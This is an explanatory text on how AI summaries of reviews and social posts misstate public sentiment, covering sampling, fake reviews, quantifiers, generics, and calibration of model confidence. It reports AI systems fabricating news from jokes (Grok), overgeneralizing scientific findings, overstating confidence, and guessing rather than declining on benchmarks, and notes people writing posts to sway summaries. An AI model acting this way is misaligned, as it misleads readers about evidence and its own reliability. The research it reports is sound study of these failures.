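In the timetable case each passenger posted once. On most platforms some people post many times, and another post from the same angry passenger adds little information about the others. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect. If n posts come from accounts that each wrote m of them, the effective sample size is:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here r measures how alike the posts from one account are. It is 1 if each account always expresses the same opinion and 0 if its posts are no more alike than posts from different accounts.

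Suppose the 12 posts in the digest came from four accounts, with three posts each. If r is 0.8, the effective sample size is 12 ÷ 2.6, or about 4.6. If r is 1, it is four, and the nine angry posts come from three of the four people. The Wilson interval then runs from 30 to 95 percent, instead of 47 to 91. With a uniform prior, the probability that most passengers are angry falls from 95 to 81 percent.

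Collecting more posts from the same accounts adds little information about public sentiment. If the correlation between posts from the same account (r) is 0.8, a thousand posts from four accounts have an effective sample size of five. A trending-topic summary that draws on a few busy accounts could therefore cite a large number of posts but have little evidence of what the public thinks.

The design effect covers only the extra chance error, not any bias in who posts, because it assumes that the four accounts are a random selection of passengers. The formula also assumes that each account posts equally often. If one passenger wrote all nine angry posts and three others wrote one calm post each, 75 percent of the posts would be angry but only 25 percent of the passengers would be. The simplest remedy is to count each account once, though one person can run several accounts.

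Copied text is harder to count because its value as evidence depends on the claim it is used to support. Suppose 50 passengers paste the same message, "The 7:15 bus never came." If they are real and sincere, all 50 endorsed the complaint, and a summary can count them as 50 unhappy passengers. But perhaps only the person who wrote the message was at the bus stop, so the 50 posts may be no better than one as evidence that the bus never came.

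### Fake reviews in Amazon's summaries

Summary systems that look for common themes can give more weight to points that many people repeat. According to Zhai and Ching, Amazon's system first extracts keywords that appear in many reviews, then assesses sentiment only in those reviews. A buyer who describes an unusual problem in unusual words may have no influence on the result, whereas an average star rating counts every rating equally.

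Zhai and Ching argue that this favors fake reviews. People paid to write praise tend to stick to general merits, while genuine buyers describe varied experiences. In archived data, reviews that the researchers classified as fake averaged 61 words, compared with 45 for the others, and were more similar to one another. When the researchers grouped the reviews by theme, 50 percent of the fake ones fell into a group, compared with 42 percent of the others. The figure for genuine five-star reviews was 44 percent, so the gap wasn't just due to praise being more uniform than criticism.

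They then examined Amazon's own keywords, using two proxies for fake reviews because nobody outside the fake-review trade knows for sure which reviews are fake. The first was whether Amazon itself sold the product, since earlier research had found that Amazon very rarely buys fake reviews. Products from outside sellers had an average of 45 keyword mentions per 100 reviews, compared with 33 for products that Amazon sold. The second proxy was a low credibility grade from RateBud, a website that rates the trustworthiness of Amazon reviews. Products with low grades had an average of 74 mentions per 100 reviews, compared with 40 for other products.

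Among products from outside sellers, those with low grades also had summary paragraphs that read about a tenth of a star more positively than those of other products. The researchers controlled for the products' ratings and categories and compared only products on the same page of search results. The difference is modest, but it adds to any boost that fake reviews give to the rating itself.

Sales moved in the same direction. After Amazon introduced the summaries in 2023, the sales ranks of low-graded products improved by about 20 percent relative to others, and those of Amazon-sold products worsened by about 10 percent.

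The results based on these proxies could have other explanations. Amazon chooses what to sell, so its products may differ from those of outside sellers in many ways. RateBud bases its grades partly on the text of the reviews, so if its method penalizes repetitive praise, low-graded products would have more repetitive reviews whether or not anyone had paid for them. The researchers also found the graded products in 2025, while the sales data cover 2022 to 2024.

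Sellers who buy fake reviews usually refund the reviewer's purchase, so faking reviews of expensive products costs more. The differences in sentiment between Amazon's products and those of outside sellers disappeared among products above $100, as expected if fake reviews caused them. This isn't proof, because expensive products may differ in other ways, but this pattern is harder to explain by Amazon's choice of products alone.

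If Zhai and Ching are right, making the system better at finding common themes would increase the bias, because the fake reviews have themes in common. Amazon's rule that "multiple customers" must share an opinion wouldn't prevent this, because a seller can easily pay several people to post the same opinion.

### How a basketball joke became news

Posts from sincere and independent people can still be worthless as independent evidence. On April 16, 2024, the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots in a loss to the Sacramento Kings, and X users joked that he was throwing "bricks," slang for badly missed shots. Grok turned the jokes into a news story in which Thompson had vandalized homes in Sacramento with actual bricks, and the story reached number five on X's trending list, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1183* (2025).

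The story included details that made it sound like ordinary reporting. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024), Grok wrote that the bricks had broken windows, the authorities were investigating, Thompson had not yet commented, and nobody was hurt. Earlier that month, Grok had turned jokes about the sun disappearing during a solar eclipse into a report that the sun's "odd behavior" had surprised experts.

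All the posts about bricks were reactions to a single game in which Thompson played badly. They were some evidence of how fans felt about his shooting, but no evidence of vandalism, because none of the posters had seen any. Reading more posts would not have corrected the error, since a system that misunderstands a piece of slang is likely to misunderstand it every time.

People may also write entries to sway the system. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studied this risk in AI summaries of political opinions and tested ways to make models more resistant. One such entry could influence a summary more than many sincere ones, and counting each account once would not prevent it.

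## What "people", "most" and "some" claim

A writer summarizing 12 posts, nine of them angry, could write "some passengers are angry", "most passengers are angry", "passengers are angry" or "the new timetable has caused a backlash". These claims need different facts to be true, and readers draw different conclusions from them.

"Some" and "most" are quantifiers, words that state how much of a group a sentence covers. The noun that names the group matters just as much. If nine out of 12 posts are angry, "most of the posts are angry" is true, but "most passengers are angry" may not be. "People are angry" is wider still, since it includes people who have never used the service. Narrowing the noun is often a better way to fix such claims than weakening the quantifier.

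### What each word needs in order to be true

| Wording | What would make it true | What a reader is likely to infer |
|---|---|---|
| "Passengers are angry" (a generic) | No fixed share | Passengers in general are angry, perhaps nearly all of them |
| "Some passengers are angry" | At least one or two are | A minority large enough to matter |
| "Many passengers are angry" | The number is large for a case of this kind | More anger than usual, perhaps a large share |
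| "Most passengers are angry" | More than half are | A clear majority, well above 51 percent |
| "A plurality is angry" | The angry group is larger than any other group | The largest group, which hasty readers may take for more than half |
| "A majority is angry" | More than half are | More than half, and somebody counted |
| "The consensus is that the change is bad" | Nearly everyone with a view agrees | The question is settled |
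| "Reactions are mixed" | Favorable and unfavorable reactions are both fairly common | A roughly even split |
| "The change caused a backlash" | Many people reacted strongly against it, because of it | Anger is widespread and new |

In logic, "some passengers are angry" is true even if all of them are. Listeners usually conclude that some are not, because a speaker who knew that everyone was angry would have said so. They expect speakers to give a helpful amount of information, as the philosopher Paul Grice described. *Does ‘Scientists believe…’ imply ‘All scientists believe...’?* (Haigh, Birch and Pollet, 2020) applies this idea to news headlines. "Experts think" can be true when only a tiny minority of experts think so, but "a few experts" would be more helpful.

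"Many" has no threshold. Three hundred angry passengers are many for a complaints desk with two employees, but they are 0.15 percent of the 200,000. In *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025), 203 English speakers used a slider to rate how accurately sentences such as "There are many horses in the image" described photographs. Ratings for "many" rose steadily with the number of objects, and "a lot of" followed almost the same curve. Ratings for "some" fell as the number grew, although the sentence remained true. Readers are therefore likely to find "some" an understatement if a digest uses it for 9 angry posts out of 12.

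Small changes of wording can also reverse the emphasis without changing the number. If the three passengers who weren't angry did like the change, "a few passengers liked the change" draws attention to them, while "few passengers liked the change" draws attention to everyone else.

"Plurality" is useful when opinions fall into more than two groups. If five posts are angry, four are pleased and three are indifferent, the angry group is the largest but makes up only 42 percent of the sample. A system that used "most" for the largest group would wrongly imply a majority.

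"Mixed" is ambiguous. Six passengers may love the timetable while six hate it, or all 12 may like the later buses and dislike the earlier ones. The company would respond differently to each, so a summary should make clear which is the case. The scoring instructions in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), which deals with conflicting reviews, treat mixed opinions as a separate category and penalize summaries that oversimplify them.

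"Consensus" and "backlash" need the strongest evidence. Even 12 angry posts out of 12 wouldn't show a consensus, because the other passengers' silence doesn't mean they agree. "Backlash" also implies a cause and usually a change. If the same nine people complained just as angrily about the old timetable, their anger isn't a backlash against the new one, but a system that reads only this week's posts can't tell whether they did.

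### How readers take a generic

"Passengers are furious" is a generic, a statement about a group with no quantifier. A generic can sound true despite many exceptions. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true although male ducks lay none, and no count of angry passengers would clearly refute "passengers are furious."

People also need less evidence to accept a generic than they assume is behind one when they read it. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes this finding, which Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman published in 2010. Participants judged sentences about invented animals, such as "Morseths have silver fur". They accepted such a sentence even when only about 10 percent of the animals had the property, but when they read it without any figures, they took it to cover nearly all of them.

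This asymmetry can make a digest misleading without anyone intending it. A writer sees a handful of angry posts and finds "passengers are furious" acceptable. A reader who sees only that sentence concludes that almost every passenger is furious. Both have used the language normally, but the reader infers a far larger share of furious passengers than the posts showed.

But invented animals are an extreme case, because readers know nothing else about them. Statements about people's opinions seem to imply less. Haigh and colleagues gave 351 adults bare phrases such as "Scientists say..." and "Experts believe..." and asked what proportion of the relevant experts each phrase applied to. The average answer was 54 percent, and about 61 percent in a second study. So "near-universal" probably overstates the share of passengers that the average reader infers from "passengers say".

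Readers varied widely around the average. Some took the phrases to mean almost everyone and others only a few, so no single figure describes what "passengers say" conveys. Haigh and colleagues expected more reflective people to give lower estimates but found no significant relationship. Making participants stop and reconsider didn't lower their estimates either.

Adding "some" to a claim or putting it in the past tense limits the claim less than one might expect. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, found that readers judged generic health headlines only slightly more generalizable than versions such as "Exercise helps some teens". Putting a headline in the past tense made no difference, so changing "passengers are furious" to "passengers were furious" may do little to confine the claim to the people who posted.

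Writers use generics for very different amounts. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) took generics from ordinary text and used language models to select the most natural quantifier for each. The result was "all" in about 40 percent of cases, "most" in about 40 percent and "some" in about 18 percent. These results come from models rather than people, but they suggest that a model learns to write from text in which the same form can stand for nearly any share of a group.

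### Generics in AI summaries of science

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) is the most detailed test of whether models broaden what they summarize. The researchers collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models, 4,300 of journal abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They compared each summary with its original by checking whether each text contained any of three kinds of broad conclusion: a generic, a claim in the present tense, or a recommendation to act.

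In one case, a trial found that a particular weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo. Shifts from a quantified claim to a generic one were the most common kind of broadening.

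The table shows how many texts out of 100 contained a broad conclusion when models summarized medical abstracts. Of the original abstracts, 20 did.

| Model | After a plain request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

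The often-quoted finding that the worst models overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases comes from subtracting those 20 abstracts from each model's count of broad summaries. DeepSeek wrote 46 after a plain request, which gives the 26, and LLaMA wrote 93 after the request for accuracy, which gives the 73. These are net figures, so summaries that narrowed a claim partly offset those that broadened one.

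Across the models, asking for accuracy raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies in the prompt may make them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one, but they haven't tested this. Telling a model to work step by step had no significant overall effect. Setting the temperature (the randomness of a model's word choice) to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent.

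For the full articles, the researchers compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries, with an interval from 3.06 to 7.70. An odds ratio this high can correspond to a much smaller difference in frequency. If 40 percent of the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, 76 percent of the models' summaries would have, which is less than twice as many. The human writers were an unusually careful group, and university press officers might have done worse.

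Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the later version they tested, is weaker than this suggests. Forty of its 100 summaries contained a broad conclusion, twice as many as the originals, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The study measured faithfulness to the original text, not whether a broad conclusion was justified. Some of the generics may have been true, but they were still additions that someone who wanted only a summary had not asked for.

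### How newer models judge the same wording

All 10 of those models date from March 2025 or earlier. A later experiment in *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) included ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, along with 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. All of them rated findings worded as a generic ("Statins reduce the risk..."), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "the study suggests". The five-point scale for generalizability ran from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

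Laypeople rated the generics about a third of a point more generalizable than psychologists did, and about half a point more than biomedical researchers did. ChatGPT-5 rated them a quarter of a point more generalizable than laypeople did and a full point more credible. DeepSeek rated them half a point more generalizable than laypeople did. So a scientist may write a generic with unstated limits in mind, and a model may treat it as applying to nearly everyone before a layperson sees the summary.

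The participants then chose the best wording for a solid but unremarkable result. Among the humans, 64 percent chose "this study suggests" and only 6 percent chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52 percent of the time, on the grounds that hedging could "dilute the message". DeepSeek mostly agreed with the humans, so not all models prefer the generic.

A model's choice among four wordings is easier to measure than its summary of a text, but it may not predict how the model summarizes. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the habit disappeared with the models of early 2025. Neither experiment tested models released in 2026.

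### From scientific findings to opinions

Sentiment summaries can broaden claims in much the same three ways. Changing "nine of 12 posters were angry" to "passengers are angry" drops the quantifier and moves the claim from last week to the present. Writing "the company should restore the old timetable" turns a complaint into a recommendation, though perhaps only two of the nine asked for it.

AI systems probably broaden claims more when summarizing opinions than when summarizing scientific papers. An abstract usually states the main result and its limits in a sentence that the system can follow closely. No passenger's post gives an overall result such as "nine of 12 posters were angry", so the system has to write that claim itself. If it has no counts, any quantifier it uses is a guess.

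The comparison may exaggerate the danger in other respects. The estimates of 54 to 61 percent for "scientists say" suggest that readers know opinions vary, and a heading such as "Customers say" may remind them that the text comes from reviews. Misreading a sentence about a drug can also do more harm than misreading one about a bus. So the percentages from science can't serve as estimates for review summaries. The direction of the error does carry over, as does the warning that a plain instruction to be accurate may not correct it.

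Models seem to handle quantifiers better when asked about amounts. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, two models' preferences for "many" or "a few" resembled human judgments when the question was about the amount of something in a picture, but not when it was simply how to describe the picture. These were small models tested on images, but a request to "summarize these reviews" is closer to asking for a description than asking about an amount.

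Counts in a table help too. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026), four models wrote quantified sentences about tables, and model-written programs checked the sentences against the data. Some programs treated "most" as "all", so a single exception counted as a refutation. These failures were concentrated in the weakest model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. For the three strongest, the programs agreed with human checkers 91.5 to 97.5 percent of the time. Capable models can therefore apply "most" correctly when given the numbers, but in Apple's system the model that writes the summary may never receive them.

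### Amazon's early summaries

Amazon's first review summaries often included a quantifier, usually "some", but still gave a poor idea of how common a complaint was. Bloomberg examined dozens of them in late 2023, a few months after the launch, and The Star published the results in *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales*.

A summary for Penn tennis balls, which had more than 4,300 ratings, said that some reviewers were disappointed with the smell. Seven reviews mentioned an odor. For the board game Brass Birmingham, which had more than 500 ratings, one of the summary's three sentences reported "mixed opinions on ease of use". Only four reviews criticized the game's ease of use. A set of mason jars had over 3,000 ratings and 16 complaints about rust, and its summary mentioned the rust. But the summary for a backpack with 21,315 ratings left out its low-quality straps,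 which more than 900 customers had complained about.

Smell complaints amounted to 0.16 percent of all ratings, and strap complaints to 4.2 percent. The system left out a complaint that was about 26 times as common as the one it included. A shopper comparing the two summaries would have thought the smell complaint was more common.

However, the ratings are a doubtful denominator because some have no text. If only one in ten of the tennis ball ratings came with text, the seven complaints would be 1.6 percent of the written reviews. Many of those reviews may not have mentioned smell, and among those that did, the share of complaints could have been as high as seven out of seven. The number of buyers who complained therefore doesn't show what people who mentioned the smell thought of it.

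This doubt weakens the contrast with the backpack less than it weakens the percentages. Smell complaints could have been as common in written reviews as strap complaints only if tennis ball buyers were about 26 times less likely than backpack buyers to add text to their ratings, which seems far-fetched.

These are hard examples that reporters picked, so they don't show how often the system failed, and they describe the product as it was in 2023. Amazon replied that the summaries were helping customers and increasing sales, and that it would keep improving them. Customers could already tap to see the counts, but they saw the summary sentence first.

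### How a true "some" can mislead

The tennis ball sentence was true, and sellers still called such sentences unfair. The case against it can be set out in steps:

1. Some customers did complain of the smell.
2. A summary a few sentences long leaves out nearly everything in the reviews.
3. Readers know this, and assume that a complaint is in the summary because it is common or important.
4. "Some" doesn't correct the assumption, since it fits seven complaints as well as 2,000.
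5. The complaint was neither common nor important.
6. Readers who make the assumption therefore come to believe something false.

The argument depends mainly on step 3. Grice's expectation supports it, because a speaker with room for three remarks about a board game would not normally use one on a difficulty that only four people mentioned. Experiments on testimonials commissioned by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, provide some direct evidence. The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2008) reports that the ads showed a few satisfied customers with specific results, such as earning an extra $2,200 a month. Depending on the ad, 31 to 58 percent of participants thought it conveyed that at least half of new users would do as well.

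Although the ads never said that their customers' results were typical, participants inferred it from the choice of examples. Fewer did so when an ad also gave the average result. In one ad, customers had lost between 48 and 72 pounds, and about a third of participants took this to mean that at least half of new users would lose 48 pounds or more. When the ad also stated that the average user lost 10 pounds, 3 percent did. The FTC still advises advertisers that unrepresentative testimonials may mislead people unless they are also told what results to expect in general.

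Shoppers may infer more or less from a review summary than from an advertisement. They know that sellers choose flattering testimonials, so they may trust a summary's selection more. Or they may have learned that every product has "some" complaints and skip the sentence that mentions them. Background knowledge can also keep people from assuming that a reported experience is typical. The FTC gives the example of a casino that advertises a $100,000 slot machine winner, which few people would consider a typical result. Buyers of tennis balls have no comparable knowledge of how often the balls smell.

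A minority can be 40 percent, so Step 4 may not be too strong, even though "some" suggests a minority. Clelland and Haigh's headlines also show that adding "some" shifts readers' judgments only a little. The space a complaint takes up may affect them more. The remark about ease of use filled a third of the board game's summary but reflected less than 1 percent of its ratings.

Step 5 is the easiest to contest in a particular case, since the denominator is uncertain and some buyers are sensitive to smells. But with seven complaints and thousands of ratings, the smell could be common only under unusual assumptions. The conclusion also applies only to readers who make the assumption in step 3. If they are only a third of shoppers, as in some of the FTC's experiments, a prominent summary would still mislead many people.

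### Rare complaints that deserve a mention

A rule that summaries may include only common complaints would fix the tennis ball sentence but cause worse failures. Suppose seven reviewers out of 4,300 say a heater caught fire. That is as rare as the complaints about the smell, but leaving it out of a summary would be indefensible. At the same rate, a million heaters would cause about 1,600 fires. Self-selection probably inflates that figure, but even a tenth of it would matter to a buyer.

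This objection defeats the rule but not the argument, because under step 3 readers expect a complaint to be common *or* important, and a fire is important. The wording could still mislead them. "Some customers reported fires" leaves open whether the risk is one in 600 or one in six, while "seven reviewers reported fires" at least gives the number of reports.

Generics are especially tempting in summaries of public sentiment. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* cites an experiment in which participants accepted 77 percent of statements like "Sharks attack people", although perhaps 99 percent of sharks never do. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026) describes one family of theories in which a generic seems justified if it is useful for survival. Rival theories explain such judgments only by how common the property is in one group compared with others.

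In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) found across three experiments that danger makes people more willing to accept a generic sentence, though the effect may be smaller than earlier work suggested. A writer who has seen seven reports may therefore think "These heaters catch fire" is a reasonable sentence, but a reader could take it to describe most of the heaters.

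A complaint can also be rare because few people are in a position to make it. Suppose four of the 300 people who posted about the timetable use wheelchairs, and all four say they can't board at the new stop. They are only 1.3 percent of the posters, but they are everyone in the sample whom the problem could affect. "Some passengers complained about access" would make the problem look minor, so it is better to count only the wheelchair users, as in "All four wheelchair users who posted said they couldn't board."

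Some cases fall between the fire and the smell, and a count alone can't settle whether to include them. Sixteen complaints about rusty lids may matter a good deal to someone who preserves food in mason jars but little to someone who keeps buttons in them, so an editor could reasonably include the rust or leave it out. An editor who includes it should write "16 customers", because "some" would leave readers to guess whether the number was 16 or 900.

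## Calibration: matching stated confidence to the evidence

In the sentence "Most passengers are probably angry," "most" describes how many passengers are angry, and "probably" expresses how sure the writer is. Calibration is the match between that stated confidence and how often such statements prove true. For example, a forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance of rain on 100 days is well calibrated if it rains on about 80 of them.

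### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a retailer tests its summary system on 100 products. For each one, the system reads the reviews, writes either "most buyers like it" or "most buyers dislike it", and gives its confidence as a percentage. The retailer then surveys enough randomly chosen buyers to find out which sentences are true.

| Stated confidence | Statements | True | Share true | Gap |
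|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 20 | 11 | 55 percent | 5 points |
| 80 percent | 30 | 21 | 70 percent | 10 points |
| 95 percent | 50 | 40 | 80 percent | 15 points |

The system is overconfident at every level, and most overconfident where it claims to be surest. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more statements:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

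N is the total number of statements, n_b is the number at one confidence level, conf_b is the average confidence at that level, and acc_b is the share of statements at that level that were true. The result is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15, or 11.5 points.

The Brier score works on single statements instead of levels:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

The confidence in statement i is c_i, from 0 to 1, and y_i is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better. The retailer's system scores 0.207.

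The two measures can lead to different conclusions. Of the 100 statements, 72 were true. If the system had attached "72 percent" to every statement, its calibration error would be zero, but readers could not use the percentages to tell which statements to trust. Its Brier score would be 0.202, slightly better than the score for the percentages it actually gave.

Researchers like the Brier score, where lower is better, because it rewards honesty. If a statement has a 70 percent chance of being true, stating 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.21, while claiming certainty gives 0.30.

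Calibration tests have sampling error too. With 11 true statements out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 34 to 74 percent, so the 5-point gap in the first row could easily be chance. The interval for 40 out of 50 is 67 to 89 percent, which excludes the stated 95 percent, so the overconfidence in the last row is unlikely to be chance.

### Truth, internal confidence and evidence

The retailer had to run a survey for every product to check its system's claims. Even where a company can afford that, passing the test doesn't prove that the system used the posts. Suppose 70 percent of timetable changes anger most passengers. A system that wrote "there is a 70 percent chance that most passengers are angry" about every change, without reading any posts, would be perfectly calibrated.

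Another standard compares a model's words with its own internal confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls this faithful calibration and distinguishes it from calibration to facts. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the usual formula for a response with N assertions:

F = 1 − (1 ÷ N) × Σ |dec(A_n) − conf(A_n)|

Decisiveness, dec, is how certain an assertion sounds to a reader, and conf is the model's internal confidence in it, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a digest contains two assertions. "Passengers are furious" has a dec of 0.95 and a conf of 0.60, while "Some passengers miss the early bus" has 0.90 for both. The gaps are 0.35 and 0, so F, which is one minus the average gap, is 0.825.

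A model can score well on this formula and still be wrong. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that makes a model's wording reflect its internal uncertainty and leaves correctness to the rest of the model's training. If the model is internally certain that passengers are furious, the statement "passengers are furious" is faithful whether or not it is true.

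Most importantly, the wording of a sentiment summary should match the evidence the system was given. If a system read 12 posts and nine were angry, it should write "Nine of the 12 posts read were angry," not "Passengers are furious." Twelve posts can't establish how passengers in general feel, so the broader claim would be unsupported even if a later survey found that 80 percent of passengers were furious.

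A system can also meet the evidence standard but fail the faithful one. A company might require a model to write the cautious sentence about nine posts out of 12 even when its internal confidence that "passengers are furious" is close to 100 percent. The sentence hides that confidence, but readers lose nothing, because they want to know about the passengers and the posts are the only evidence about them.

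### Getting a confidence figure out of a model

Researchers obtain a model's confidence in three main ways, and each runs into trouble with summaries.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took these probabilities for the letters A to D in multiple-choice questions and rescaled them to add up to 100 percent. For trivia questions without options, they had the model answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and took the probability of "true". The raw probabilities are harder to interpret in a free-flowing summary, where a low probability for "furious" may mean only that "angry" would have fit equally well.

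Asking the model for a percentage is simpler and works with any model, including those whose makers hide the token probabilities, but the answers are often poor. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), when small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters are simply asked for their confidence, they give close to the maximum more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

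The third way is to ask the model the same question many times and see how often its answers agree. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), "1961" and "August 4, 1961" count as agreeing on a birth date because neither contradicts the other. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that a measure of this type was the most robust signal it tested, but repeated runs take a lot of computing.

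A system that reads the same 12 posts 20 times may write "passengers are furious" every time. This agreement across runs shows that the system reads those posts consistently, but the sample is still only 12 passengers. An engineer could easily mistake the agreement for 100 percent confidence about public sentiment.

### Tests of stated confidence in 2025 and 2026

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) reports a preregistered study, in which the researchers fixed their plan before collecting data. On average, recent models' confidence still exceeded their accuracy. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and were underconfident on the easiest. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, gave more nuanced estimates.

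Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon study that compared people with four language models on trivia, football results, Academy Awards and a drawing-recognition game. Both the people and the models tended to overestimate how well they would do.

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 frontier models to state their confidence, graded them by Brier score, and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline. Overconfidence can cause this. A model that is right 70 percent of the time but always claims certainty scores 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering "50 percent" to everything.

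Models' stated confidence seems to be poorly calibrated partly because it leaves out usable information they have about their own reliability. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the numerical patterns inside models as they answered. One direction in those patterns tracked accuracy and was well calibrated. The models' stated confidence followed another direction that was almost unrelated to the first, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). When the researchers adjusted the stated confidence to follow the accuracy signal, calibration error fell substantially.

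There is a similar gap when models hedge in ordinary words. In 2024, Yona and colleagues proposed a score that averages faithfulness evenly over all levels of internal confidence, so a model can't do well merely by being sure most of the time. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for the best current models. The bottom of that range is no better than the score of a model that stated everything with complete certainty, which would get 0.5 because its internal confidence, averaged evenly from 0 to 1, is 0.5.

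Nearly all of this work scores short answers to factual questions, whereas a digest is a paragraph. Band and colleagues studied longer texts in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024). They called a text calibrated if its readers could make calibrated forecasts about related questions, and they trained a small Llama 2 model to write paragraphs with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". That definition suits summaries because it judges a text by what readers can correctly conclude from it. Longer material is still hard to score. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that earlier methods for measuring faithful calibration could not handle the long reasoning that recent models write before answering.

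None of these tests had a model state its confidence in a judgment about public opinion. The finding about hard tasks is a reason to expect overconfidence there, since it is very hard to work out what 200,000 people think from 12 posts.

### What readers believe the model knows

Readers see only a model's text, so they may be badly informed even when its internal confidence is accurate. Steyvers and colleagues measured the difference between a model's confidence and its readers' confidence in experiments with 301 US participants. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions, with an explanation for each, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were so hard that most people had to rely on the explanation. When participants overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right only 33 percent of the time.

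The researchers then paired correct answers with incorrect ones and checked how often the correct answer had received the higher confidence. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

| Model and task | Model's internal confidence | Readers of its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75 percent | 59 percent |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75 percent | 60 percent |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 78 percent | 59 percent |

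The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers picked up little of that information. Readers also trusted the models too much overall on the multiple-choice questions. Steyvers and colleagues call the mismatch in trust the calibration gap and the mismatch in telling right answers from wrong ones the discrimination gap.

In a further experiment, the researchers used explanations of three lengths that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers adjusted their confidence to the wording, but they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A review summary that devotes three fluent sentences to four complaints may gain credibility in the same way.

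Matching the opening phrase to the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the responses where the phrase happened to fit, and it did not make participants' own answers more accurate. Two of the study's models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, were out of date by 2025, and its GPT-4o was the small "mini" version. The result about readers should stay valid longer than the result about models, since people still can't see token probabilities.

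Matching a sentiment summary's wording to the model's internal confidence can make the summary more misleading, because a model can be certain about a public it has barely sampled. In that case, "I am sure that passengers are angry" would accurately convey the model's confidence but mislead readers about the strength of the evidence.

### How often models guess

In November 2025, the firm Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics to test how models behave when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests that reward right answers without penalizing wrong ones encourage models, and the laboratories training them, to attempt every question. Its index therefore penalizes wrong answers but not refusals.

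Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of incorrect answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, answers 15 wrongly and declines 15, its rate is 50 percent.

The rates below come from the benchmark's page and two Artificial Analysis announcements, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Effort is a setting for how much work a model does before it answers.

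| Model | Effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55 percent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50 percent |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11 percent |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4 percent |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4 percent |

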